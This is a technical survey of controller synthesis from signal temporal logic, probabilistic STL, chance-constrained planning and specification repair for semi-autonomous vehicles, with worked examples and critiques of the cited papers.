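# Controller synthesis and specification repair with signal temporal logic around the VeHICaL project

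## How a controller is computed from a signal temporal logic specification

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on physical quantities that change over time, such as the speed of a car or the temperature of a room. An STL formula can require a car to stay 0.4 m from its neighbor for the next two seconds, or a room to reach 20 degrees at some point in the next hour. Engineers first used STL for monitoring, where they recorded or simulated a system's behavior and checked whether the formula held. In 2014, researchers at Caltech and the University of California, Berkeley, used it for controller synthesis, where they took a formula and a model of the system and computed control inputs that make the formula true.

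Two 2016 papers address practical problems in controller synthesis. One considers requirements that depend on an uncertain prediction from a learned model. The other considers requirements that no controller can satisfy, where the designer needs to know which part to change. Some of the researchers who wrote them soon worked on VeHICaL, a large project on semi-autonomous vehicles.

### VeHICaL and the work before it

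VeHICaL stands for Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems. The project studied machines that share control with people, mainly cars with human drivers and drones with human operators. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for it with a five-year, $4.6 million "Frontier" award, which the TerraSwarm Research Center announced in *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award* (2016). Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley led the project, with colleagues at Berkeley, Caltech and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. CPS-VO (2018), a community site for research on cyber-physical systems (physical equipment under software control), gives the original term as September 2016 to August 2021, but the project ran longer. The summary slide *VeHICaL*, by Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, puts the end at August 2022, and a later slide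 by Seshia and colleagues puts it at August 2023.

Neither 2016 paper came out of this grant. Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues presented the repair method in April 2016, in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They credit IBM and United Technologies, through the iCyPhy consortium, and TerraSwarm, a research center for networked sensors and actuators. Sadigh and Kapoor posted a first version of the paper on uncertain predictions, *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, in October 2015. The conference version, *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, followed in June 2016. In a footnote to it, they write that Sadigh worked on it at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Kapoor's employer.

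Neither paper appears in VeHICaL's online publication list, which the project labels as partial, or in the shorter list at CPS-VO. The website does list Dorsa Sadigh's 2017 dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, which has a chapter on each paper. Seshia and S. Shankar Sastry, both VeHICaL investigators, supervised the dissertation and co-authored the repair paper. The papers are therefore groundwork by people in the project and should not be credited to the grant.

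### Formulas and their margins

The smallest part of an STL formula is a predicate, a single inequality on the signal, such as "speed is at most 1". "And", "or" and "not" combine predicates into larger formulas, and so do three temporal operators. Each operator carries a time window from a to b, counted from the current moment:

- "Always φ" holds if φ holds at every moment in the window.
- "Eventually φ" holds if φ holds at one or more moments in the window.
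- "φ until ψ" holds if ψ is true at some moment in the window and φ holds from now up to that moment.

Operators can be nested, as in "at every moment of the next 10 seconds, φ must hold at some point between 1 and 6 seconds later". The formula's bound is the length of signal needed to evaluate it, which here is 16 seconds, the sum of the two upper limits.

A yes-or-no verdict is a poor guide for an optimizer, since it gives no hint of how close a failed attempt came. STL therefore has a second reading, robustness, which is the margin by which a signal satisfies a formula (positive) or violates it (negative). For a predicate of the form "μ is greater than zero", the robustness is just the value of μ. Everything else follows by recursion, with ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t:

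- ρ(not φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ and ψ, t) = min( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) )
- ρ(φ or ψ, t) = max( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) )
- ρ(always φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(eventually φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same t′
- ρ(φ until ψ, t) = the maximum, over the same t′, of min( ρ(ψ, t′), the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′ )

Suppose a car's speed at three successive steps is 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The predicate "speed is at most 1" has margins of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so "always at most 1" has robustness 0.1, the smallest margin. "Eventually at least 0.85" has margins of −0.25, −0.05 and 0.05, so its robustness is 0.05, the largest. Suppose also that the gap to the next car is 1.0, 1.7 and 2.3 at these steps, and that the speed must stay at most 1 until the gap is at least 2. Each step's value is the smaller of its gap margin and the lowest speed margin so far,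 which gives min(−1, 0.4) = −1, min(−0.3, 0.2) = −0.3 and min(0.3, 0.1) = 0.1. The robustness is the largest of these, 0.1, and the formula holds because this is positive.

This number depends on one critical instant, so a car that drives at 0.9 throughout gets the same 0.1 as one that reaches 0.9 only once. Computing it also means comparing margins in different units, here speed and distance, so changing the units can alter which requirement looks tightest.

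### From a formula to an optimization problem

The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), a standard industrial technique. At each time step, it observes the current state, computes the best sequence of inputs over a short horizon, applies only the first input, then repeats the process. Replanning lets it correct for errors in the model. Raman and colleagues showed at a 2014 control conference how to add an STL formula to MPC as a constraint. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017), the journal version, describes the method in full.

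Each planning step becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Linear dynamics fit into such a program directly: the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the input. The difficulty is the formula, because a minimum is not a linear function. Raman and colleagues get around this with a standard device, the "big-M" constraint. To make a variable p equal the minimum of r₁, …, rₙ, they add a 0-or-1 variable zᵢ for each rᵢ, choose a constant M much larger than any of the values, and require:

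- p ≤ rᵢ for every i
- z₁ + … + zₙ = 1
- rᵢ − (1 − zᵢ)M ≤ p ≤ rᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)M for every i

When zᵢ is 1, the last line forces p to equal rᵢ. When zᵢ is 0, its bounds on p are too loose to have any effect. For example, with margins 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and M = 10, setting z₁ to 1 forces p to be 0.4, which violates the requirement that p be at most 0.1. Only z₃ = 1 satisfies all the constraints, and it gives p the correct minimum, 0.1. For a maximum, p ≥ rᵢ replaces p ≤ rᵢ. The translation works upwards from the predicates, one operator and one time step at a time, until a single variable represents the robustness of the whole formula. A final constraint requires that variable to be positive. The solver can also maximize it, or allow a slightly negative value when nothing better exists.

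Raman and colleagues also give an encoding that takes less computation and tracks only whether each part of the formula is true. It uses roughly one 0-or-1 variable per predicate at each time step, while the robustness encoding uses one per operator at each time step. On a trivial system with 30 time steps, three of their four test formulas took the solver less than 0.14 seconds under either encoding. The fourth, which had "eventually" nested inside "eventually" over three signals, took 0.22 seconds with the true-or-false encoding and 239 seconds with the robustness encoding.

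Some formulas need no integer variables. If a formula uses only "and", "always" and linear predicates (negated or not), as "always at most 1" does, and the rest of the problem is a linear program, then the whole problem is a linear program and can be solved in polynomial time. Collision avoidance falls outside this class because a car can keep clear of another by being ahead of it, behind it or to either side, and the solver has to make a choice for every "or". The driving problems in both 2016 papers involve such choices.

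For requirements that must hold forever, such as "always φ" with φ bounded, the method plans over twice the bound of φ and keeps recent inputs in the problem as fixed values, so that a new plan cannot undo what an earlier one achieved. Raman and colleagues prove that the infinite run then satisfies the formula if the solver finds a plan at every step, which the proof does not guarantee. The proof also assumes an exact forecast of every outside disturbance over the planning window.

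### When the environment may be hostile

A disturbance such as another driver's behavior is hard to forecast exactly. In *Reactive Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2015), Raman, Donzé and colleagues replaced the exact forecast with a worst-case disturbance and tested the method on building climate control and autonomous driving.

The specification for such a problem usually takes the form of a contract, which separates the assumptions about the environment from the guarantees that the system owes when those assumptions hold. Without assumptions the task is often hopeless, since no car can avoid another that may accelerate without limit. The controller now needs an input sequence that meets the guarantees for *every* disturbance that the assumptions allow. There are usually infinitely many of these, and a MILP cannot list them all. Counterexample-guided synthesis builds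 up a short list of the ones that matter. The loop, as Ghosh and colleagues use it, runs as follows:

1. Find a control sequence that satisfies the formula for at least one allowed disturbance.
2. Hold that control sequence fixed and search for the allowed disturbance that gives the lowest robustness. This is another optimization problem, with the environment now choosing.
3. If even the lowest robustness is positive, stop: the control sequence works against everything the assumptions allow.
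4. Otherwise, add the disturbance to the list of counterexamples and look for a control sequence that works against the whole list.
5. If one exists, go back to step 2. If none exists, stop and report that the specification is unrealizable.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the loop with a race. The controlled car has limited acceleration and must exceed a speed of 0.5 whenever its rival does. The rival may accelerate at up to 2. One counterexample is enough here, because no control sequence can meet the requirement if the rival accelerates at 2 throughout.

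The loop may also run forever, because each new control sequence can have a new weakness when the set of disturbances is infinite. Ghosh and colleagues limit the number of rounds and return "unknown" if the loop reaches that limit without an answer. This result is much weaker than the verdict in step 5, which rests on a definite list of disturbances that no single control sequence can handle. Even after that verdict, a driver who watches the other car and reacts might succeed, because the loop looks only for one sequence, fixed in advance over the horizon, that handles every disturbance. Replanning allows some of that reaction, but each plan must first handle every disturbance as a fixed sequence.

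### Limits, and what newer encodings have changed

The later methods inherit several limits from this construction. Each plan covers a finite horizon at least as long as the formula's bound, so requirements that span a long time produce large optimization problems. The constraints apply only at sampled moments, so the proofs do not cover what happens between samples. The dynamics must also be linear, but a car's forward and sideways motion depend on the sine and cosine of its heading. Ghosh and colleagues therefore use a linear approximation around the current state and update it at each planning step. A guarantee for this approximation does not fully carry over to the real car, and the difference between the two tends to grow towards the end of the plan.

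STL synthesis is NP-hard, so (unless P = NP) any method that always finds a solution when one exists will take exponential time on some problems. In practice, solving time depends mostly on the number of binary (0-or-1) variables, which Kurtz and Lin (2022) reduce in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*. Their encoding uses none for "and", because it only has to ensure that the robustness is *at least* p, and the constraints p ≤ rᵢ do that without the rest of the big-M encoding of a minimum. For "or" and "eventually", they number the alternatives in binary and use one variable per digit. For "always A and eventually B" over 100 steps, the standard encoding needs 200 binary variables and theirs needs 7. The worst case for formulas in general is still exponential, and the older encoding tends to be faster on short horizons.

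Smith and Leahy (2026) write in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that MILP remains the dominant approach and still scales poorly. They instead use a solver designed for logical formulas that contain arithmetic. On randomly generated tasks for teams of robots, their method was 50% to 96% faster than SCIP, an open-source MILP solver, with the largest gains on long horizons. It was slower than Gurobi, the commercial solver that Raman and colleagues had used. The robots moved along the edges of a graph, which is much simpler than steering a car.

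Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani (2026), in *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants*, address the restriction to linear models instead. With nonlinear dynamics, the compact encodings still apply in principle, but they produce nonlinear mixed-integer problems, which can be far harder to solve. Earlier researchers had replaced the 0-or-1 variables with continuous weights without losing exactness. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues show how that can fail, using a system with one input between −1 and 1 and two alternative goals, only one of which is reachable. If the starting guess is above 0.5, the solver can drift towards the unreachable goal and get stuck there, although an easy solution exists on the other side.

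Their own method makes the choices explicit by expanding the formula into implicants, which are sets of inequalities at particular times that together suffice to satisfy it. For "at both of the next two steps, A must hold within two steps", counting from step 0, the three minimal implicants are A at step 1, A at step 2, and A at steps 0 and 3. The method ranks the implicants using a rough trajectory from a smoothed version of the problem, then tries them in that order with an ordinary nonlinear solver until one works. In tests with several nonlinear vehicles or robots moving at once, it was faster than a mixed-integer formulation and found solutions that the continuous weights had missed. A bad ranking only slows the search, which can still reach every implicant. The weak point is the nonlinear solver, because if it fails on an implicant that has a solution, the search misses that solution.

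## Control when the requirement depends on uncertain predictions

The methods described so far treat every number in the specification as known, or at least as bounded. But a car that must keep clear of another has to predict the other car's position over the next few seconds, and that prediction may be wrong. Planning for the worst case often makes the controller very cautious. Sadigh and Kapoor instead put the uncertainty into the formula. Their probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL) keeps the operators of STL but turns each predicate into a chance constraint, which requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability.

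### Predicates with a probability attached

A PrSTL predicate depends on the signal ξ and on a random variable α. This variable stands for whatever the system has to estimate, such as another car's speed or the position of an obstacle. The predicate holds at time t if

P( λ(ξ(t)) < 0 ) > 1 − ε

Here λ is a function of the state and α, and the condition is met when λ is negative. The designer tolerates a probability of failure of up to ε, which lies between 0 and 0.5 and can differ between predicates. The distribution of α comes from sensor data and changes as more data arrives, so a path can satisfy a formula at one moment and violate it a second later.

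"And", "or" and the temporal operators then combine the predicates as in ordinary STL, so each probability applies to only one predicate at one moment. This makes "or" strict. If exactly one of A and B is always true, each with probability 0.5, then "A or B" is certain, but it fails in PrSTL at ε = 0.05 because neither A nor B reaches 95% by itself. "And" and "always" are lenient because many small risks can add up while each predicate still meets its threshold.

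To negate a predicate, Sadigh and Kapoor reverse the inequality inside the probability, which gives P(λ > 0) > 1 − ε. A predicate and its negation can then both fail. If a point is free of obstacles with probability 0.7 and ε is 0.05, "free" fails because 0.7 is below 0.95, and "blocked" fails because 0.3 is too. A predicate and its negation can never both hold, since each would need more than half of the probability. If α has only one possible value, every probability is 0 or 1 and PrSTL reduces to STL.

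Yoo and Belta (2015), in *Control with probabilistic signal temporal logic*, proposed a different logic with the same name. Their controller maximizes the probability of completing the task, whereas a PrSTL controller minimizes an objective, such as distance from the goal, while keeping each predicate above its threshold.

### From a probability to a convex constraint

Checking a predicate means computing the probability that λ is negative, which is hard for most distributions. It is easy if λ = αᵀx, where x is the state and α is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Bayesian linear classifiers have this form. Such a classifier uses the sign of αᵀx to separate free positions from blocked ones, and it learns a distribution over the weights α rather than a single best estimate.

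The derivation takes four steps:

1. For a fixed x, αᵀx is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables and is therefore Gaussian, with mean μᵀx and variance xᵀΣx. Its standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which equals ‖Σ^½x‖.
2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives P(αᵀx < 0) = Φ(−μᵀx / ‖Σ^½x‖), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
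3. This probability exceeds 1 − ε exactly when −μᵀx / ‖Σ^½x‖ > Φ⁻¹(1 − ε). By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) = −Φ⁻¹(ε).
4. Rearranging gives μᵀx − Φ⁻¹(ε)‖Σ^½x‖ < 0.

In their intermediate lines, Sadigh and Kapoor divide by the variance xᵀΣx and leave out the square root, but their final constraint is correct.

For ε = 0.05, Φ⁻¹(ε) is about −1.645, so the constraint is μᵀx + 1.645‖Σ^½x‖ < 0. The mean prediction must be on the safe side by more than 1.645 standard deviations. The norm ‖Σ^½x‖ is convex in x and stays convex when multiplied by a nonnegative number. The coefficient −Φ⁻¹(ε) is nonnegative when ε ≤ 0.5, so the states that satisfy the constraint form a convex set, which a solver can search efficiently. At ε = 0.5 the second term vanishes, and the constraint is the same as if the mean prediction were certain. Above 0.5 the coefficient is negative and convexity is generally lost.

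As in ordinary STL, formulas built only from "and", "always" and these predicates need no integer variables, so the planning problem is convex if the dynamics are linear and the cost is convex. Other formulas lead to a mixed-integer semidefinite program, which is harder than a MILP and includes constraints on whole matrices. Sadigh and Kapoor use two 0-or-1 variables for each part of such a formula at each time step. One enforces that part and the other enforces its negation, because one can fail without the other holding.

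### The control loop

The controller is a form of MPC with an added learning step. At every time step, it reads the sensors, updates the distribution of α, and uses the new distribution to retranslate the formula into constraints. It then plans as the earlier STL controllers do, linearizing the dynamics and holding the recent trajectory fixed.

When a formula extends beyond the planning horizon, Sadigh and Kapoor optimistically assume that an "always" requirement holds at every step past the horizon. A plan can therefore meet all its constraints and still take the vehicle somewhere with no safe way to continue.

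### Three simulations

In the first of Sadigh and Kapoor's simulations, a quadrotor flies from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) under a ceiling whose position is initially unknown. It senses a grid of points around its body, labels each as free or blocked, and updates a Bayesian classifier. From 0.1 seconds onwards, it must stay in the region to which the classifier assigns a probability above 0.95 of being free. Each plan covers 20 steps of 0.03 seconds. The first planned path went through the real ceiling because the classifier had little data and placed the boundary wrongly. New readings corrected the boundary before the quadrotor reached the ceiling, so it arrived at its goal safely.

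The second simulation makes the battery level uncertain. The quadrotor has to climb to a target 0.9 m up, but it may rise above 0.1 m only if the logarithm of its battery level has at least an 80% probability of exceeding a minimum. The variance of the uncertainty, tσ², grows with time. With σ = 0, the quadrotor flew normally. With σ = 10, it stayed below 0.1 m, well short of the target. That setting is extreme, because after one second the expected logarithm has to exceed the minimum by about 8.4. For natural logarithms, this means a battery level about 4,500 times the minimum.

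The third is a right turn at a red light, with another car approaching. The controlled car has the other car's position and heading but only a Gaussian estimate of its speed, with standard deviation σ = 0.4. At every step, the two cars must be at least δ = 0.4 apart in one of four directions (ahead, behind, left or right), with ε = 0.2. Each plan covers the next 20 steps of 0.1 seconds each.

An error in speed becomes a larger error in position the further ahead the car plans. After two seconds, the standard deviation of the other car's position along its direction of travel is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Being 80% sure requires a margin of 0.84 standard deviations, so the required gap is 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.8, or about 1.07, compared with about 0.74 after one second. The gap to the side stays at 0.4 because the heading is known. The car turned in front of the other one when Sadigh and Kapoor set σ to 0, but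 waited for it to pass when they set σ to 0.4.

In these runs, the controller becomes more careful as uncertainty grows. Sadigh and Kapoor present individual trajectories and do not count violations over repeated runs, so their results do not measure how often the controller would fail.

### Faster planning, and planning to look

Sadigh and Kapoor also did not show that the simulated controllers run in real time. They report that each optimization took less than 2 seconds on a 2.3 GHz processor, but the quadrotor needs a new input every 0.03 seconds and the car every 0.1 seconds.

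Dey, Sadigh and Kapoor tried to speed this up in *Fast Safe Mission Plans for Autonomous Vehicles* by removing the integer variables. Their planner grows a tree of random points from the vehicle's position towards the goal and discards points that are off the road or inside a known obstacle. A PrSTL controller then connects the remaining points, using only convex constraints. The vehicle follows the shortest branch for a few steps, updates its beliefs and grows a new tree.

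They tested this on a simulated robot driving a quarter of the way around a circular road with triangular obstacles. Staying outside a triangle means being beyond at least one of its three sides, so every obstacle adds an "or" at every step. When all the obstacles were known, computing the trajectory took 20.99 seconds with the original method and 1.42 seconds with the tree. When the robot had to learn where some obstacles were, the times were 16.98 and 2.13 seconds. The original method took less time with unknown obstacles than with known ones because the classifier replaces each "or" with a single convex constraint.

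For the unknown obstacles, however, Dey and colleagues set ε to 0.5, which made it easier to fit a straight boundary to a triangle. The robot hit nothing, but it had no safety margin, so this test gives little evidence of how fast planning would be with one.

The original controller is also limited to learning from what it happens to sense along the way. *Active Perception and Control from PrSTL Specifications* (Rodrigues da Silva, Kurtz and Lin, 2021) plans over the robot's beliefs as well as its position, so a plan can include a detour to get better measurements. In one example, a robot must be 95% sure that it is within 0.25 of a target's center in each direction, so the standard deviation of its position estimate has to fall from about 0.32 to about 0.15. Measurements are accurate only in a "light" area away from the target, so the robot goes there first and then returns. In another example,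 a robot arm carries a camera that is blocked once the arm picks up an object, so the arm has to point the camera at the destination before grasping the object.

Their method uses a counterexample-guided loop. A logical planner proposes a sequence of regions, a random search looks for a trajectory through them, and each failure rules out further proposals of the same kind. Future measurements are unknown, so the planner assumes each will take its most likely value. In 100 simulated runs of the first example, the robot's beliefs stayed close to the plan, but the plan's probabilities still depend on this assumption about measurements.

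### What the stated probability covers

In PrSTL, a requirement such as "always stay in the free region with probability 0.95" means that the probability of being in the region is above 0.95 at each moment. This is much weaker than a 95% chance of staying in the region for the whole run. If the errors at 20 steps were independent, the chance of staying in the region for all 20 would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

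Errors at different steps are often related, which can make the requirement much more likely to hold throughout the plan. In the right-turn example, the only unknown is one speed, which the model keeps constant over the plan. If the car stays behind the other one throughout, a speed that brings them too close at one step tends to do so at others, and the chance of keeping the gap at all 20 steps is still at least 80%. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related can use Boole's inequality, which bounds the probability of at least one failure by the sum of the failure probabilities at each step. A 95% guarantee over 20 steps then allows a failure probability of 0.25% per step, and the margin rises from 1.645 to about 2.81 standard deviations.

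Even the guarantee for a single moment requires calibrated beliefs, meaning that events given a probability of 95% happen about 95% of the time. For example, the quadrotor's first plan satisfied a 95% constraint but led through the ceiling. An overconfident classifier has a small Σ, which produces a small margin when a large one is needed. Sadigh and Kapoor argue that the Gaussian form is not very restrictive, because it covers Bayesian linear classifiers and can approximate other distributions with a single peak. However, a single peak does not describe a driver who will either brake hard or speed up, because a Gaussian centered between the two would give the highest probability to something the driver is unlikely to do.

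*Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic* (Jha, Raman and colleagues, 2018) presents a similar logic, developed independently at about the same time, although Sadigh was an author of both papers. A chance constraint in this logic can cover several inequalities at once, so a designer can limit the probability of hitting *any* obstacle at a given moment. The method uses Boole's inequality to divide that risk among the inequalities, equally at first. It then moves risk from constraints with room to spare to those that restrict the plan, such as those for the nearest obstacle. When the permitted risk is below 0.5, this logic needs only one 0-or-1 variable where PrSTL uses two.

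Jha and colleagues planned a path through a map with uncertain walls, then counted collisions in 10,000 randomly drawn versions of the map. With the permitted risk set to 0.01, the path hit something in 8 versions, a rate of 0.0008. With the risk set to 0.001, it hit nothing. In a test where a car passes a truck that may change lanes, the limit was 0.015 and the observed failure rate was 0.0004. The method is therefore quite cautious, and in the map test the limit held over the entire path, not just at each moment. However, the random maps came from the same Gaussian distributions that the planner used, so the test checks the mathematics but not whether a real perception system would produce accurate distributions.

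### Guarantees for a whole run

Other researchers apply the probability requirement to the entire formula, so the run as a whole must satisfy it with probability at least 1 − ε. Mehr, Sadigh and colleagues (2017) did this for the signals that control how many cars enter a freeway, in *Stochastic Predictive Freeway Ramp Metering from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, which is on VeHICaL's publication list. The uncertainty comes from the random arrival of vehicles, not from perception or learned components. They model arrivals with Poisson distributions whose means are 40 vehicles per time step on the freeway and 15 on each ramp.

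Traffic flow depends on whether a stretch of road is congested, so even simple arrival patterns produce complicated distributions further along. Mehr and colleagues avoid computing these distributions by drawing random arrival scenarios and looking for one plan that satisfies the formula in all of them. A smaller ε requires more scenarios. Every scenario contains only fixed numbers, so the usual MILP encoding applies, but each added scenario makes the problem larger.

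Mehr and colleagues use an example with two stretches of freeway and require the queue on the second ramp to fall to 10 cars or fewer within every five steps, with probability at least 0.5. They chose a low probability threshold because a high one can leave no feasible plan when arrivals are heavy. A plot shows the queue repeatedly falling below 10. They give no success rate, number of scenarios or comparison with another controller, so the example demonstrates the method but does not measure its benefit.

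*Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control With Signal Temporal Logic Constraints Under Stochastic Disturbances* (Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues, 2019) starts from a required probability for the whole formula and divides the permitted risk among its parts until each predicate has its own limit. Knowing the range of the disturbances and an interval that contains their mean is enough, so they need not be Gaussian. The method was tested in 200 simulations of 23 hours of temperature control in a building, with a permitted risk of 10%. In 6.5% of the runs, the cautious constraints had no solution at some point, and the controller switched to maximizing expected robustness. All 200 runs met the specification, and the fans used 18% less energy on average than with a worst-case controller.

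When a neural network makes the predictions, even the range of possible errors may be unknown. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*, measure the errors instead. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a predictor's past errors into a bound on its next one, whatever the distribution. They take recorded trajectories of other cars or pedestrians that were not used to train the predictor. For each trajectory, they find the largest prediction error over all time steps and agents, after scaling the errors so that distant time steps do not dominate. With 99 trajectories and a permitted risk of 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest of these maximum errors.

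A new trajectory will stay within this bound at every time step with probability at least 95%. The guarantee covers the whole run because each recorded value is the worst error over a whole run. The controller draws a ball around each predicted position, with a radius set by the bound, and finds a plan that satisfies the formula wherever the agents are within these balls. Yu and colleagues also prove that if the controller replans during the run and a plan exists at the start, then with probability at least 95% it can keep finding plans until the end and the run satisfies the formula.

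For a 5% risk, the method needs at least 19 recorded trajectories. Bounding each of 20 time steps separately and adding up the risks would take 399, even with a single agent. But the method requires more computation than PrSTL's convex formulas do, because searching for the worst position in each ball adds nonconvex constraints, and replanning adds more of them as the run goes on.

The 95% probability is also an average over possible recorded datasets and new situations, so a controller could do much worse at one difficult intersection and still reach 95% overall. The guarantee also requires that the recorded trajectories come from the same distribution as the new ones and that other agents do not react to the controlled vehicle. Yu and colleagues consider this reasonable when the vehicle drives cautiously enough to have little effect on pedestrians. It is less plausible for a right turn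 into traffic, where the other driver may brake when the car pulls out. Yu and colleagues suggest versions of conformal prediction that tolerate some change in the distribution, but these would make the balls larger and the car would drive more cautiously.

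## Finding and repairing the cause of an unrealizable specification

Every added safety margin makes it more likely that no plan can meet the whole specification. When none can, the solver reports only that the problem is infeasible, and the designer has to work out which of many constraints to change. Ghosh and colleagues developed algorithms that locate the conflicting requirements and propose new numerical values for them. They implemented these in a toolbox called DiaRY.

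### From an infeasible program to new numbers

The diagnosis relies on a standard feature of MILP solvers. For an infeasible program, the solver can return an irreducibly inconsistent system (IIS), which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold, but can if any one of them is taken away. If a program requires x ≤ 1, x ≥ 2 and x ≥ 0, the IIS consists of x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2, and x ≥ 0 plays no part in the conflict. The method then works as follows:

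1. Translate the specification into a MILP and try to solve it. If this fails, drop the cost function and keep only the constraints.
2. Ask the solver for an IIS.
3. Trace each constraint in the IIS back to the STL predicate it came from, and collect all the constraints that these predicates produce over the planning horizon.
4. Loosen each collected constraint with a slack variable, so that f ≤ 0 becomes f ≤ s with s ≥ 0. The constraints that describe the system's dynamics get no slack.
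5. Find the slacks with the smallest norm, usually their sum. If the program is still infeasible, it contains another conflict, so go back to step 2 and loosen more constraints.
6. Turn the slacks into a repair. A new threshold moves by the largest slack that its predicate needed at any step. A new time interval is instead the longest stretch over which the predicate needed no slack.

Designers can protect a predicate from change or give it a weight that increases the penalty on its slack. The repairs change only thresholds and time intervals, so they never add an exception, reorder tasks or remove a clause.

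Ghosh and colleagues prove that the method is sound, meaning that the repair is minimal and makes the problem feasible at the time step where it originally failed. They also prove that it is complete, meaning that it finds a repair if the permitted changes include one. Both results cover only the sampled problem over a finite horizon, so the controller may still reach a later step where the problem is infeasible. For hostile environments, the proofs also assume that the counterexample-guided loop finishes.

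The minimality proof has a gap when the norm is a sum. The solver minimizes the sum of the slacks over all time steps, but the new threshold depends only on the largest slack. Suppose a conflict could be resolved by a slack of 0.3 at one step or by slacks of 0.2 at each of two steps. The solver returns the first solution because the second adds up to 0.4, so the threshold moves by 0.3 although 0.2 would have been enough.

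### A smaller box or a slower car

In the paper's main example, two cars approach an intersection at right angles. Each starts at rest, 1 m from the point where their paths cross. The other car accelerates at 2 m/s², and the controlled car must accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². The specification also forbids the cars from being inside a 1 m wide box around the crossing point at the same time. The other car is in the box from about 0.71 to 1.22 seconds. Within its permitted accelerations, the controlled car enters the box at 0.82 seconds at the latest and leaves at 1.10 seconds at the earliest. Both cars are therefore in the box at once whichever acceleration it uses, so the requirements conflict.

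With a time step of 0.2 seconds, the smallest repair shrinks the box. A slack of 0.26 moves the edge that the controlled car reaches first from −0.5 to −0.24, and a slack of 0.07 moves the edge where the other car leaves from 0.5 to 0.43. The designer can instead choose to repair the acceleration limits. A slack of 0.82 then lowers the minimum acceleration from 1.5 to 0.68, and the controlled car arrives later.

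The method chooses the smaller box because 0.26 + 0.07 is less than 0.82. Unless the designer sets weights, it therefore weakens the safety requirement and keeps the acceleration limit unchanged. Like robustness, this comparison depends on the units. If the designer measured time in tenths of a second, 0.82 would become 0.0082, and changing the acceleration limit would be the smaller repair.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude from the smaller box that the cars will not collide and that the original requirement was too demanding. Their conclusion holds only at the sampled moments. With an acceleration of 1.5, which reproduces their slacks, the controlled car is at −0.25 after 1.0 seconds, just short of the smaller box, and the other car is at 0.44 after 1.2 seconds, just beyond it. At 1.1 seconds, however, both cars are inside it, and their positions are only about 0.23 m apart. Under every permitted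 acceleration, the cars are in the smaller box together at some point between samples. Slowing to 0.68 is much safer, because the cars then share the original box for only about 0.01 seconds.

### Changing the assumptions or the guarantees

A contract offers two places for a repair, because the designer can weaken the guarantees or strengthen the assumptions about the environment. In one race example, the contract assumes that the rival's initial speed is at least 0.5. It guarantees that the controlled car's speed is always at least 0.5, with acceleration between −1 and 1. The controlled car starts at rest, so it breaks the guarantee immediately. Ghosh and colleagues obtain three repairs:

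- If changing the guarantee costs more, the assumed initial speed rises to 0.56. The rival actually starts at 0.55, so the assumption is false and the contract holds vacuously, whatever the controlled car does.
- If changing the assumption costs more, the guarantee needs slacks of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.11 at the first three steps. The largest slack lowers the required speed to −0.01, which a parked car satisfies.
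- If the time interval changes instead, the guarantee begins after 0.6 seconds, when the slacks have fallen to zero. The car still has to reach a speed of 0.5 and maintain it.

The paper restricts which changes are allowed in order to rule out vacuous repairs. However, the first two repairs require no action from the controlled car, and only the delay preserves the purpose of the requirement.

The race that illustrated the counterexample-guided loop is unrealizable because a rival that accelerates at 2 passes 0.5 before the controlled car can. The repair algorithm trims the assumed range of the rival's acceleration just enough to exclude a counterexample and reruns the loop, repeating both steps until a plan exists. The February 2016 version of the paper gives the resulting upper bound as 1.24 in one place and 1.22 in another. In the sampled model, any bound up to 1.25 works, because the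 rival then reaches at most 0.5 after two steps and the controlled car reaches 0.6 after three. Both values are therefore valid, but 1.24 fits the trimming step of 0.01 better. In continuous time, the bound would have to be 1, because a rival that accelerates any faster passes 0.5 first.

The rival can still accelerate at 2 after the designer tightens the assumption, and the repaired contract's guarantee then no longer applies. Such a repair is useful only when the designer can make the assumption true or has good reason to believe it.

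### Three case studies

Ghosh and colleagues also tested the method on two driving tasks and an aircraft power system:

| Task | Conflict | Proposed repair | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | A car behind in the next lane would hit the controlled car | Acceleration limit from 1 to 3.5, speed limit from 1 to 1.54 | 2 s |
| Left turn | The light turns red while the car waits in the intersection | Acceleration limit from 1 to 11.903, speed limit from 1 to 2.42 | 5 s |
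| Aircraft power | Slow switches leave an essential circuit without power for too long | Maximum switch delay from 80 to 40 ms, or power back within 160 ms instead of 100 ms | 326 s |

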